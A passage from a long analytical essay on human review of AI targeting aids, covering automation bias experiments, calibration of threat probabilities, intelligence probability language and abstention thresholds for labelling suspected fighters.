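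The result on algorithm aversion is much less convincing. Kahn and colleagues conclude that both groups rejected correct advice far more often than they followed wrong advice. They say the comparison covers only advice that contradicted a participant's first answer, but it also seems to include rounds in which the AI agreed with the cadet. With 236 cadets, five easy rounds each and AI advice in four of the nine conditions, there should be about 524 rounds with AI advice. Only half of those would contradict the cadet, yet the comparison contains 516. If rounds with agreement were included, a cadet who started with the right answer and kept it would be counted as rejecting correct advice.

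This problem doesn't undermine the finding about wrong advice. If anything, the comparison understates the cadets' advantage, because people who start with more right answers have more of them to lose.

### Random advice about whom to kill

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) provides the strongest evidence of deference. Participants in a simulated drone mission saw eight images for 0.65 seconds each, half marked with an enemy symbol and half with a symbol for civilian allies. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to remember which symbol it had carried. A robot gave its opinion, and participants answered again before choosing whether to fire a missile. The instructions reminded them that mistakes could kill children.

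The robot disagreed with participants at random in half of the 12 rounds. It told them it could make mistakes, but they didn't know that its advice was random and never learned whether they had been right. When the robot disagreed, participants reversed their identification 58.3% of the time in a laboratory experiment with 135 people and 67.3% of the time in an online experiment with 423. When it agreed, they almost never changed their answer. Decisions about whether to fire followed the same pattern, with reversals in 61.9% of disagreements in the laboratory and 66.7% online.

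In the first experiment, accuracy was 72.1% before the advice and 53.8% after the robot disagreed. In the second, it fell from 65.0% to 41.3%, worse than tossing a coin. These averages make it possible to estimate *a* and *b* by treating the robot's opinion as the label under review:

| | Right labels approved | Wrong labels approved | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1, first answer | 72% | 28% | 2.6 |
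| Experiment 1, final answer | 91% | 66% | 1.4 |
| Experiment 2, first answer | 65% | 35% | 1.9 |
| Experiment 2, final answer | 85% | 80% | 1.1 |

The calculation assumes that people's first answers were equally accurate whether or not the robot later disagreed. It may be slightly too pessimistic for the second experiment, because the study's statistical model found that people were somewhat less likely to abandon a correct answer. Still, participants' first answers contained useful evidence, and most of it was lost once they heard the robot. If half the entries on a list were correct, approval based on first answers in Experiment 1 would raise precision to 72%, compared with only 58% for approval based on final answers.

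Switching may have been reasonable. Participants' initial confidence averaged about 55 out of 100, and those who reversed had been less sure than those who didn't. In the second experiment, participants rated the robot as better at the task than themselves. If the robot had been right 95% of the time, the same deference would have improved their accuracy. But a reviewer who defers to an accurate machine still adds little evidence about which of its labels are wrong.

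### Aversion among military personnel

Experiments with serving and trainee personnel have found less deference. *Black Box Warfare* (2026), by Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross, used a replica of a real military targeting aid. According to the abstract, reprinted in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), the two experiments involved 2,015 Israeli military personnel and found strong algorithm aversion, especially when a strike would cause high collateral damage. In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026), Shereshevsky writes that participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers than from software, but that the difference disappeared when the information was more detailed. He reports no evidence of automation bias but warns that this is a single study with clear limitations.

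This is important evidence against the assumption that soldiers always trust a computer more than a colleague. However, comparing approval rates for two sources doesn't show whether reviewers can tell right labels from wrong ones. Suppose they approve 80% of the targets that officers propose and 65% of those that software proposes, regardless of whether the targets are genuine. They would be averse to the software, but the ratio of their approval rate for right labels to their approval rate for wrong ones would be 1 for both sources. Similarly, an explanation that raises approval of AI targets improves the review only if it raises approval of right labels more than of wrong ones.

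*The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, by Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues, describes a 2024 experiment in which Australian trainee officers watched video clips as if operating a remote gun and decided whether to shoot a person who appeared. The screen showed a correct AI label, an incorrect one or none. The labels had no statistically significant effect, either for 54 trainees who saw clear clips or for 27 others who saw blurred ones. Many trainees said they stopped trusting the AI after its first visible mistake.

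With so few participants, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect. The trainees also had about 20 seconds per clip and usually a clear view of the weapon. Even in the clear clips, though, when a person in military clothing had an incorrect label, the estimated chance of a correct decision fell from 94% if the person held a rifle to 32% if they held an oddly shaped camera. Trusting a correct label might have prevented some of those shootings, so ignoring the machine isn't necessarily safer.

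Survey evidence is consistent with these results. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) reports a survey of officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges, whose trust in AI depended on conditions such as human control, precision, non-lethal use and international oversight. The survey covered strategic decisions and measured stated trust, which may differ from what the same officers would do with a queue of targets.

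### When people defer and when they resist

Research outside the military also finds both tendencies. In *Algorithm appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) found that people often prefer algorithmic to human judgement. They also cite earlier work in which people kept that preference after seeing the algorithm make a mistake, unlike the Australian trainees, who lost trust. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) cites a 2025 systematic review that found under-reliance was more common than over-reliance, with large differences between settings.

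People seem to defer to a machine most when they are unsure of their own answer and can't check the machine's. Holbrook's participants had to rely on a fleeting memory and received no feedback, whereas the Australians could look at the weapon and notice the AI's errors. An aid's good record can also encourage complacency. Kahn and colleagues cite a review that found people made more automation bias errors when the aid was constantly accurate than when its accuracy varied.

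Aversion is more likely when the stakes are high, as in the Israeli experiments, or when relying on a machine looks bad. *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025) reports that people doing ordinary paid work accepted about 14% fewer AI recommendations when an evaluator could see how much they relied on them. Officers whose superiors demand more targets may instead feel pressure to accept more recommendations.

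Relying on AI can also help overall. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), people checking legal claims followed some wrong recommendations but caught most of them, and they gained more from good advice than they lost from bad advice. The AI did better than unassisted people at every part of the task. If a targeting aid's error rate is unknown, we can't assume that relying on it will help overall.

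Reviewing a Lavender label is more like Holbrook's task than the Australian one, because a reviewer can't see membership on a screen and rarely learns whether a man who was killed was a fighter. Reviewers could therefore plausibly defer to the label, although the stakes could make them less likely to.

### From experiments to war

Horowitz and Kahn tested members of the general public partly because they saw no reason to expect soldiers to perform differently on this task, but the cadet experiment suggests that they do. Cadets may also differ from sergeants and from mid- to late-career officers, whom Kahn and colleagues recommend testing next.

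The tasks are also unlike most targeting. Participants can check an aircraft's wing shape, but no single feature shows that a man belongs to an armed group. The advice in the experiments was wrong half the time. A fielded aid might be wrong one time in ten, so its users would have more reason to trust it and fewer chances to practise catching mistakes. None of these experiments reproduces months of night shifts, or the grief and anger of people who have just lost friends.

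*Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of AI advisers in military decisions, notes that most earlier work on machines and moral choices used short interactions and two-option dilemmas. Real systems also influence which choices people see. In ordinary automation bias, a commander sees several plausible targets and gives the recommended one too much weight. But War on the Rocks (2026) warns that AI can narrow the options before the commander knows there was a choice. Kahn and colleagues couldn't test for this narrowing, because participants could reconsider an answer only after receiving advice.

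Kahn and colleagues note that if procedures require staff to trust software more than its accuracy warrants, the mistake lies with the command rather than with the operator's psychology. An officer who approves Lavender's names because he has to treat them almost as orders may have no automation bias, and training him to be sceptical won't change the instruction.

### Changing the review

A common proposal is to make reviewers judge the evidence before they see the machine's score. Holbrook and colleagues cite a trial on planning healthy meals in which such "cognitive forcing" measures, meant to make people think before accepting advice, reduced overtrust. *ContextBuddy* (2025), a paper on computer security alerts, cites evidence that delaying the advice can also make experienced analysts rely on it too little.

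Participants in the aircraft and drone experiments answered before receiving advice, and many then abandoned their answers, so asking for a verdict first isn't enough by itself. The system would also have to save that verdict and prevent the reviewer from overwriting it. In Holbrook's first experiment, requiring the first answer to match the label would have cut approvals of wrong labels from 66% to 28%, but it would also have raised the share of right labels blocked from 9% to 28%. A commander could send mismatches to someone else rather than reject them all.

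The reviewer also must not know that the software has flagged the person. If every file in the queue belongs to a suspect, the reviewer can infer the flag even when the score is hidden. Mixing in files of people with low scores would help, but it would add work and intrude more on the lives of people nobody suspects.

Requiring reviewers to write a reason against the label is an easier change. For Christo, the reviewer might write that a brother in the army would explain the calls, and for the Kabul driver, that an aid worker would carry the same containers. This lowers *b* only if the reviewer can then investigate the alternative. Otherwise, reviewers will soon write "no contrary evidence found" by default. ContextBuddy similarly shows security analysts evidence for and against each type of attack without recommending one. Explanations that only support the machine's answer are riskier.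 *AI, Take the Wheel* cites work in which they led people to defer blindly.

A second reviewer who hasn't seen the first verdict can make a target list much more accurate. If two reviewers each approve 90% of members and 30% of others, and their errors are independent, both will approve 81% of members and 9% of others. The ratio between the two approval rates rises from 3 to 9, and a list that was half right before review becomes 90% right. If the second reviewer sees the first approval and always agrees, the ratio stays at 3.

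However, the judgments of two people who read the same misleading file aren't independent. Suppose that 20% of the non-members have files that would fool anyone, such as a mistranslated message, and that each reviewer separately approves one in eight of the rest. Each still approves 30% of non-members, but both now approve the same 21%, so the ratio is only 3.8 and precision is 79%. Giving the second reviewer a different source, such as the original recording, would help more than adding a third reader of the same translation.

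Minimum review times would at least prevent 20-second approvals. In the aircraft experiment, people switched about 3.5 percentage points more often after AI advice in the harder rounds, but those rounds had both time pressure and more hidden features, so time pressure alone may not be the cause. Spending ten minutes on each of Lavender's 37,000 names would take 100 analysts about six days at ten hours a day. That is feasible in a long war, provided the analysts have real evidence to examine.

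An army could test which of these changes works by adding files with known answers to the ordinary queue and counting approvals. If reviewers approved 97% of the known members and 95% of the known civilians, the ratio of the two rates would be 1.02, and the review would add almost nothing. The civilians in the test would have to resemble the system's likely mistakes, such as soldiers' brothers and rescue workers. Otherwise, reviewers could score well by catching errors that the software rarely makes.

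## Showing reviewers a calibrated uncertainty

A targeting aid could show reviewers a probability instead of a threat label. This helps only if the probability is calibrated and reviewers use it well, and both are harder to achieve than they sound.

### From a score to a probability

Even a real probability, as opposed to a raw score, can be badly wrong if it rests on the wrong base rate. Developers often train a classifier on as many members as non-members, since a realistic mix would contain too few members to learn from. Suppose such a model gives a man 95%. That figure is right for a population in which half the people are members. In odds it is 19 to 1, and because the training odds were even, the evidence about him has a likelihood ratio of 19. The correction swaps the training base rate for the real one:

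> corrected odds = model's odds × (real prior odds / prior odds in training)

At a base rate of 1%, the man's odds are 19 to 99, a probability of 16%. At 0.1%, they are 19 to 999, or 1.9%.

| Score from the half-and-half model | Likelihood ratio | Probability at a 1% base rate | Probability at a 0.1% base rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4 | 3.9% | 0.4% |
| 95% | 19 | 16% | 1.9% |
| 99% | 99 | 50% | 9.0% |
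| 99.9% | 999 | 91% | 50% |

On a screen that doesn't correct for the base rate, scores of 95% and 99% look almost the same. At a 1% base rate, a man who scores 95% is probably a civilian, while one who scores 99% is as likely as not to be a member.

The correction takes one line of code, but it assumes that each clue is as common among members, and among non-members, as it was in training. It would fail if the non-members in training were random townspeople and the ones in the queue were mostly soldiers' brothers. It also needs a base rate, which in war is usually a guess. If the true base rate could be anywhere from 0.5% to 2%, the man's 16% could be anywhere from 9% to 28%. An honest display would show all of this:

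| Item on the screen | Example |
|---|---|
| Probability | Of 100 people with files like this one, about 16 are members |
| Range | 9 to 28 |
| Base rate used | 1 in 100, from an estimate of the group's size |
| Independent sources | Two: phone records and an informant (the watchlist entry copies the informant's tip) |

### Measuring and repairing calibration

To check calibration, testers need people whose true status they know. They group these people by the probability the model gave them, then plot the share of each group who were members against the group's average probability. In this plot, called a reliability diagram, a calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal, and an overconfident model's points fall below it at high probabilities.

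The usual summary is the expected calibration error, the average gap between the stated probability and the actual share, weighted by the size of each group. It can hide the error that matters most in targeting, as this invented test of 1,000 people shows:

| Stated probability | People | Actual share of members | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 600 | 5% | 5 points |
| 50% | 300 | 30% | 20 points |
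| 90% | 100 | 60% | 30 points |

The weighted average error is 12 points, but the model is off by 30 points in the bottom row, which holds the people an army strikes. Checking a stated 90% to within three points would take almost 400 people of known status from that row alone.

The fix is to measure how often people with each score turned out to be members, using cases that the model didn't train on. The charity in the first section did this with ten bins. A common alternative, isotonic regression, estimates a probability for each score and never lets it fall as the score rises. If people who score 70 turn out to be members less often than people who score 60, the method merges the two groups and assigns both the share of members in the combined group. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) used isotonic regression to correct a language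 model's stated confidence, fitting it on 40% of their questions and testing it on the rest.

Recalibration doesn't improve how well a model ranks cases. A program that assigned everyone the base rate would be perfectly calibrated but wouldn't help reviewers tell threats from non-threats. Language models' AUROC, a measure of ranking ability, mostly falls between 0.70 and 0.85 on realistic factual questions, according to *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026).

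### Prediction sets

Another approach lets the model give several labels when it is unsure. Conformal prediction, the best-known version, comes with a guarantee about how often the set includes the true label. Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, describe the procedure. Suppose developers want the sets to be right 90% of the time and have 99 cases with known labels:

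1. For each case, they subtract the probability that the model gave the true label from 1. A large result means that the model did badly.
2. They sort the 99 results from smallest to largest and take the 90th as the cut-off. Say it is 0.7.
3. For a new case, the set includes every label to which the model gives a probability of at least 0.3.

The guarantee holds for any model, though a poor one produces larger sets. It requires only that the old and new cases be exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them together wouldn't change their statistical pattern. War can quickly break that assumption, for instance when bombing forces many people to move.

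The guarantee is also an average over all cases, and Cresswell and colleagues warn that it may not hold within subgroups. This can seriously mislead reviewers when targets are rare. Suppose 10,000 people in a population of a million are members. The software gives 20,000 people the single label "member", correctly for 5,000 of them, and gives everyone else the single label "non-member". It is wrong about 15,000 non-members and 5,000 members, so 98% of its sets contain the correct label, yet three out of four "member" labels are false. Developers can limit the false positive rate by calibrating members and non-members separately, but a limit of 5% would still allow 49,500 false flags among the 990,000 non-members.

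### When nobody learns the truth

All these methods need cases with known outcomes, and targeting aids have very few. A weather service finds out the next day whether it rained. An army that kills a suspected fighter may never find out whether he was one, and it learns even less about the people it decided not to strike. It therefore can't check whether the low scores are accurate, or find out how many fighters it missed.

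The outcomes that an army records may be its own side's judgments. In the Haymaker campaign, the US military recorded everyone killed apart from the intended targets as an enemy. Suppose an army strikes 100 people whom its software rated 90% likely to be members of an armed group, and 60 of them are. Investigators later find that ten of the others were civilians, and the army records the remaining 30 as enemies by default. Its files now show 90 members out of 100. On a reliability diagram, this point lies exactly on the diagonal, which indicates perfect calibration, although the true share is 60%.

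If engineers then retrain or recalibrate the software on these files, they will build the error into it. They would find nothing to correct at 90%, and the software would use the 30 wrongly recorded men as examples of members. More files wouldn't help, because the same rule produced every entry.

The blind check missing from the SKYNET slides would help here too, if people outside the strike unit did it on a sample from every score band. It would be slow and leave many cases unresolved, but the results could list those as "unknown". Even ordinary intelligence estimates rarely get such scrutiny. In *Why Assessing Estimative Accuracy is Feasible and Desirable*, Friedman and Zeckhauser write that the US intelligence community does not systematically assess the accuracy of its estimates, and they reject the common excuse that doing so would be impossible or unwise.

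### Whether the display improves decisions

*Using AI Uncertainty Quantification to Improve Human Decision-Making* (Marusich, Bakdash and colleagues, 2023) reports one of the more careful tests, run by researchers at the US Army Research Laboratory and the University of Texas at Dallas. In it, 445 people read short descriptions of individuals and made a yes-or-no judgement about each, such as whether a student would pass a class. Some worked alone, some saw an AI's prediction, and some also saw how uncertain the prediction was. Seeing the prediction raised accuracy a great deal. Seeing the uncertainty as well raised it a little further, by a margin that only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.049). Seven of the 148 people who saw the uncertainty did better than the AI, compared with two of the 150 who saw only its prediction.

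The benefit is real but small, and the conditions were favourable. Both answers were correct equally often, so the test didn't include a rare group. The researchers also used the true answers to vet the uncertainty figures before showing them. They write that doing this without known answers would be "reckless and naive", and a targeting aid doesn't have known answers.

Their vetting was also weaker than it looks because it relied on the Brier score, the squared difference between a probability and the outcome (1 or 0). On a yes-or-no question, a score below 0.25 means little more than that the probability was on the correct side of one half. Correct predictions would therefore get low scores whether or not the probabilities were calibrated. A reliability diagram would have been a better test.

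Prediction sets have had mixed results. In their main experiment, Cresswell and colleagues gave 450 people one of three labelling tasks. Participants worked with no help, a fixed list of the model's top three labels, or a conformal set. The sets beat the fixed lists on all three tasks. When people labelled the emotion in Reddit comments, which resembles judging Christo's posts, they were right 59.1% of the time with the sets and 55.4% with the lists. The model's top answer was right 67.2% of the time, so people would have done better by always accepting it. In *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling*, Zhang and Kamali (2024) found that on easy images the sets were no better than simpler displays, and sometimes worse. The sets helped somewhat on images unlike those the model had trained on, especially when the sets were small.

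*Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) warns against generalizing from any single experiment of this kind. A simpler objection to using prediction sets for threat labels is that, when only two labels are possible, a set containing both doesn't tell the reviewer which is more likely, while a probability of 16% does.

#### Fluent explanations

Language models add another difficulty because they usually present their conclusions in confident prose. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked 301 people to read a model's explanation of its answer and estimate the chance that the answer was correct. The models' internal probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.78. People who read the standard explanations scored 0.59 to 0.60, not much better than guessing.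 Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at spotting errors. A long, fluent summary of a suspect's file may have the same effect on an analyst.

Steyvers and colleagues also had the models write explanations that began with phrases such as "I am not sure", then selected those whose wording happened to match the model's internal confidence. With these explanations, people judged the answers' reliability better, but their own answers were no more accurate. They could tell that an answer was doubtful without knowing the right one.

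The models in that study, GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o, are old. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (2026) argues that calibration remains a problem, particularly when models work as agents that decide whether to gather more evidence or act.

#### Learning from feedback

People can learn to correct for an overconfident AI. Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, showed 200 people an AI's answers about coloured dots, with the AI's stated confidence in each answer, and asked whether the AI was right. The AI was right half the time. With an overconfident AI, participants judged correctly in 55% of the first ten rounds and 87% of the last ten. They accepted 62% of the AI's wrong answers at the start and 19% at the end. When the experimenters reversed the scale, so that high confidence meant a probable error, 44% of participants never really adapted.

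That is encouraging, but participants found out after every round whether they had been right. Reviewers of threat labels seldom do, so they may do no better than these participants did at first. The known-answer files suggested earlier for testing reviewers could also give them this feedback. The study's confidence figures were also unusually informative, since someone who used them perfectly could have been right 97% of the time.

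#### Null and negative results

Newer studies mostly show that a good confidence figure does little on its own. Xu and colleagues tested more than 420 people and GPT-5-mini on questions that included spotting deception. They used calibrated confidence to choose between the AI's answer and the people's, which raised accuracy from 68.9% to 69.3%. The AI was wrong and the people were right on only 8.9% of the questions, and the confidence figures didn't distinguish those questions from the rest.

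They also tried showing people the AI's two most likely answers on the questions where it was least sure. People's accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, slightly above the AI's 37.7%. But the gain was concentrated on questions the AI got right, where accuracy rose by 17.4 percentage points. An army needs reviewers for the cases where the AI is wrong, and there the rise was only 5.3 points and not statistically significant.

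Other displays changed behaviour without making people better at finding errors:

- In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), marking the uncertainty of individual words made people agree with the AI more. Marking the uncertainty of relations between statements made them check outside sources less.
- *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) describes research in which hedged wording made people accept fewer answers, right and wrong alike.
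- In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), an explanation of the AI's uncertainty didn't affect people's confidence in their decisions. On a scale from 1 to 7, it averaged 5.78 with that explanation and 5.78 with none.

A reviewer who sees "16%" and never opens the phone records has misused even a correct number.

*Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (2026) discusses a possible reason calibrated probabilities disappoint. Suppose a display gives each of 100 men a 70% probability of being a member, and 70 of them are members. A reviewer who knows the town feels sure about half of the men. If 95% of that half are members and only 45% of the other half are, the 70% probability is right on average but too low for the first half and too high for the second. The probabilities would have to be calibrated separately for each level of the reviewer's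 confidence.

Many reviewers of threat labels know only what is in the file that the software has already used, so they may count the same evidence twice. A reviewer who sees a figure of 70% and then reads about six calls to soldiers may conclude that the true figure must be higher, even though the 70% already accounts for those calls. The screen should therefore list the evidence included in the figure, so that reviewers adjust it only for new information.

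Most of this evidence comes from members of the public doing tasks unlike targeting. About a third of the reliance studies reviewed in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) only simulated the AI. It is therefore reasonable to expect a calibrated display to help somewhat, but not to rely on it as the main safeguard.

### Percentages, frequencies and words

The same result can appear as "16%", "16 in 100" or "very unlikely". *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) cites earlier research finding that words feel more natural, while numbers are more precise and less ambiguous. "16 in 100" is a natural frequency, a format the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer has long recommended for explaining medical tests. It is useful in targeting because the designer has to specify which 100 people it refers to, and the reviewer is reminded of the other 84. Still, the format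 may matter less than getting the number right. In a second experiment with 600 people, Marusich and colleagues found no difference in accuracy between a needle and a dot plot, or between a single figure and a distribution.

US intelligence agencies have argued about words and numbers for decades. An article from the CIA describes how the Defense Intelligence Agency tried adding percentages to two of its main product lines in January 1976. Today's rule is Intelligence Community Directive 203, from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the agencies. ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), as the directive is titled, ties each term to a band:

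| Term | Alternative term | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | Remote | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | Highly improbable | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | Improbable | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | Roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| Likely | Probable | 55–80% |
| Very likely | Highly probable | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | Nearly certain | 95–99% |

The man with the uncorrected 95% is on the border between "very likely" and "almost certain". If the base rate is 1%, he is "very unlikely" to be a member, and if it is 0.1%, there is "almost no chance". But the bands are so wide that Christo could be "likely" to be a soldier at either 56% or 79%. The scale also has no term for probabilities below 1%, where almost everyone in a scored population belongs.

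The directive also forbids analysts to put a likelihood and a confidence level in the same sentence. Likelihood is how probable the event is, while confidence depends on the basis for the judgement. An analyst with excellent sources can have high confidence that a man is very unlikely to be a fighter, but a hurried reader may notice only the word "high". The National Intelligence University notes that the flawed 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons programmes used confidence language without explaining it.

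According to an opinion piece in The Cipher Brief, the seven-point scale is restrictive and cumbersome, and analysts seldom use it. Software could apply the bands automatically, but this would not correct a wrong probability.

### The Abbottabad estimates

In spring 2011, President Obama's advisers had to judge whether Osama bin Laden was living in a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan. *Handling and Mishandling Estimative Probability* (Friedman and Zeckhauser, 2014) quotes an account in which the leader of the CIA team put the chance as high as 95%, the agency's deputy director said 60%, most people were at about 80%, and some went as low as 40% or 30%. Obama complained of "probabilities that disguised uncertainty" and reportedly concluded that the odds were about fifty-fifty.

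Friedman and Zeckhauser argue that Obama could have combined the estimates. If one urn has 40% red marbles and another has 80%, someone who draws from one of them at random has a 60% chance of red. For a bet placed now, "40% to 80%" therefore means the same as "60%". By the same logic, equally credible estimates of 40%, 60%, 80% and 95% average to 69%. Friedman and Zeckhauser would give less weight to the lowest estimate, because the team that produced it had been told to be sceptical. They think Obama gave the low estimates too much weight. Kay, in *The Point Of Probabilities*, rejects this reading of Obama's "fifty-fifty". If Obama only meant that nobody knew, he wasn't giving any estimate too much weight.

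Bin Laden was there, but that doesn't prove the 95% estimate was right. Events with a 40% chance also happen quite often, and one outcome isn't enough to judge anyone's calibration.

Averaging makes sense only when the estimates rest on the same evidence, as they largely did here. Friedman and Zeckhauser give a contrasting example in which two analysts both start from a 5% chance that a country will attack its neighbour. One learns of secret arms imports and raises the estimate to 30%, while the other learns of unannounced air force exercises and raises it to 40%. If each had known what the other knew, both would have gone higher. Bayes' rule gives 84% if the two pieces of evidence are independent, compared with an average of 35%. A commander who receives one estimate from an analyst and another from a targeting aid can't tell whether to average them without knowing how much evidence they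 share, so the screen should show the number of independent sources.

Friedman and Zeckhauser (2014), in *Analytic Confidence*, distinguish three meanings of confidence: how reliable the evidence is, how widely reasonable people could differ, and how much new information could change the estimate. They call the last one responsiveness, and it bears most directly on whether to act now or wait. For the man at 16%, a useful line on the screen might be: "Identifying the number he called will take an hour. This has an 80% chance of lowering the figure to 5% and a 20% chance of raising it to 60%." Weighted by their probabilities, the two outcomes must average 16%, or the current estimate is wrong. In Kabul, a similar line could have shown the strike team what a few days of watching Ahmadi's usual errands might reveal.

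## Letting the system decline to label

A targeting aid can withhold a label from a person it has scored when the evidence is too weak, which is called abstention. How strong the evidence must be depends on how bad each kind of mistake is, and a short calculation turns a judgement about those mistakes into a threshold.

### Chow's rule

In 1970, C. K. Chow worked out when a recognition system should refuse to answer. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives a two-class version in which a wrong answer carries a penalty of 1 and a refusal carries a smaller penalty, *c*. If *c* is 0.2, the system should label a person a member when the probability of membership is above 80%, label them a non-member when it is below 20%, and refuse in between.

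That version treats both mistakes as equally bad. For a threat label, let C be the cost of labelling a non-member and M the cost of missing a member. If a person's probability of membership is *p*, labelling costs (1 − *p*) × C on average, and not labelling costs *p* × M. Labelling is the cheaper choice only when

> p > C / (C + M)

If a false label and a miss are equally bad, the bar is 50%. If a false label is 99 times as bad as a miss, the bar is 99%. It should be higher still if a reviewer can settle doubtful cases correctly and the burden of review is small. If a false label counts as 99 units of harm, a miss as 1 and a review as 0.1, the bar rises to 99.9%.

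The evidence needed to reach the bar also depends on the base rate:

> required likelihood ratio = (C / M) × (non-members / members)

With C at 99 times M and a base rate of 1%, that is 99 × 99, or about 9,800. The two versions of SKYNET's classifier had ratios of about 280 and 6,250. At a 1% base rate, their flags would mean probabilities of 74% and 98.4%, so neither version could label anyone on the strength of a flag alone. This table shows how common members must already be before each body of evidence is enough:

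| Evidence | Likelihood ratio | Lowest base rate for a 99% bar | Lowest base rate for a 90% bar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christo's file, if a brother explains most of it | 8 | 93% | 53% |
| Christo's file, if the clues are independent | 210 | 32% | 4.1% |
| SKYNET, first forest | 280 | 26% | 3.1% |
| SKYNET, second forest | 6,250 | 1.6% | 0.14% |

SKYNET's actual task was far harder than any of these. With 1,000 couriers among 55 million selectors, a 99% bar requires a likelihood ratio of about 5.4 million. To meet it, a classifier that found half the couriers could raise no more than five false alarms in the whole country.

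A system that kept to a 99% bar would therefore label almost nobody in a general population from phone records and posts. It could still label people in places where members are already common, such as a known training camp, or people with one very strong piece of evidence against them, such as an entry on a captured unit roster. Some people score far above the threshold, and the evidence against them may be much stronger than it is for the average flagged person.

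Showing that a system meets the bar is also difficult. For a classifier that finds half the members, a ratio of 9,800 means about five false alarms per 100,000 non-members. The plausible range for SKYNET's second forest, 3.5 to 15.8 per 100,000, includes that rate, so the test couldn't show whether the classifier met the bar.

### Coverage against error

Coverage is the share of cases that a system labels. Raising the bar reduces errors and coverage together. The ten independent signs from the first section show how steep the trade can be. This time, 100,000 people in a population of a million are members, a base rate of 10%:

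| Bar | Signs needed | People labelled | Wrongly labelled | Share of members found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 10 | 610 | 5 | 0.6% |
| 97% | 9 or more | 4,765 | 129 | 4.6% |
| 90% | 8 or more | 18,160 | 1,431 | 17% |

Going from 99% to 97% looks like a small concession, but it multiplies the labels by eight and the wrong ones by about 25.

*Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers* (2025) explains that developers can either fix the coverage, meaning the share of cases the system labels, and minimise the error, or fix the error and maximise the coverage. An army that demands a certain number of targets a day has fixed the coverage and must accept the resulting error rate. Israeli officers said they did this in Gaza by lowering the threshold on days when they had too few names. Lowering a threshold from 99% to 90% implies that a false label is only nine times as bad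 as a miss, rather than 99 times. A commander can make that change without having to defend it. Recording how much worse a false label is than a miss before an operation, and logging every later change, would at least make the decision visible.

### Handing the case to a person

Abstention often means passing the case to a human. In learning to defer, developers train a program to decide whether the classifier or a person is more likely to be right about each case. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) points out that existing methods assume the person's accuracy never changes. It cites a radiologist who made a critical misdiagnosis after reading 162 cases in a day, more than triple the usual 50. The paper's program takes simulated fatigue into account and gives hard cases back to the AI once the person is too tired. That may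 be sensible for sorting photographs, but for threat labels it is safer to give no label when the reviewer is exhausted.

Deferral also doesn't remove the need for strong evidence. A reviewer's approval multiplies the odds of membership by its likelihood ratio, as in the section on automation bias. If a reviewer approves 90% of members and 30% of non-members, that ratio is 3. With a 99% bar, approval can then justify a label only for people whose probability of membership before review was 97% or above. For someone at 50%, the ratio would have to be 99, so a reviewer who approves 90% of members would have to approve fewer than one non-member in a hundred. Few reviewers could do that without new evidence. Most deferred cases should therefore end without a label, even if the reviewer is inclined to approve them.

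In commercial uses, unlike in targeting, a miss is worse than a false alarm. Singh, Srikantha and Lakhanpal (2026), in *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention*, tested abstention on 15 data sets from fields such as fraud detection and medicine. They assumed that a miss was ten times as bad as a false alarm, so a case needed only a 9% probability to be flagged. Deferral saved money as long as reviewers were wrong less than about 18% of the time. Their most cautious method deferred 72% of cases. An army that used such a method on thousands of names would leave its reviewers with a long queue.

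People may also do worse on deferred cases than their usual accuracy suggests. *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (Bondi, Koster and colleagues, 2021) describes an early experiment with photographs from automatic wildlife cameras in the Serengeti. Individual volunteers had been about 96% accurate at telling whether a photograph contained an animal. The researchers gave 198 people 80 photographs that an AI had deferred, chosen so that the AI's guess was right on half of them.

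| What participants saw | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| No message | 58.4% |
| Only that the AI had deferred | 61.9% |
| Only the AI's guess, when it was wrong | 41.9% |

Bondi and colleagues suggest that people concentrated harder when they knew a case was difficult. Showing the AI's guess lowered overall accuracy, because people and the AI tended to fail on the same photographs, and a wrong guess made unsure people more likely to answer wrongly. Bondi and colleagues don't expect the exact pattern to hold for other tasks, but it supports telling a reviewer that the software declined to label a case while hiding its guess. It also shows that deferral has limits when the reviewer has only the evidence the software couldn't classify.

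### Whether language models abstain when they should

Language models now summarise intelligence files, and they often answer when they should decline. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on questions with no definite answer and found that training models to reason made them 24% worse at abstaining on average.

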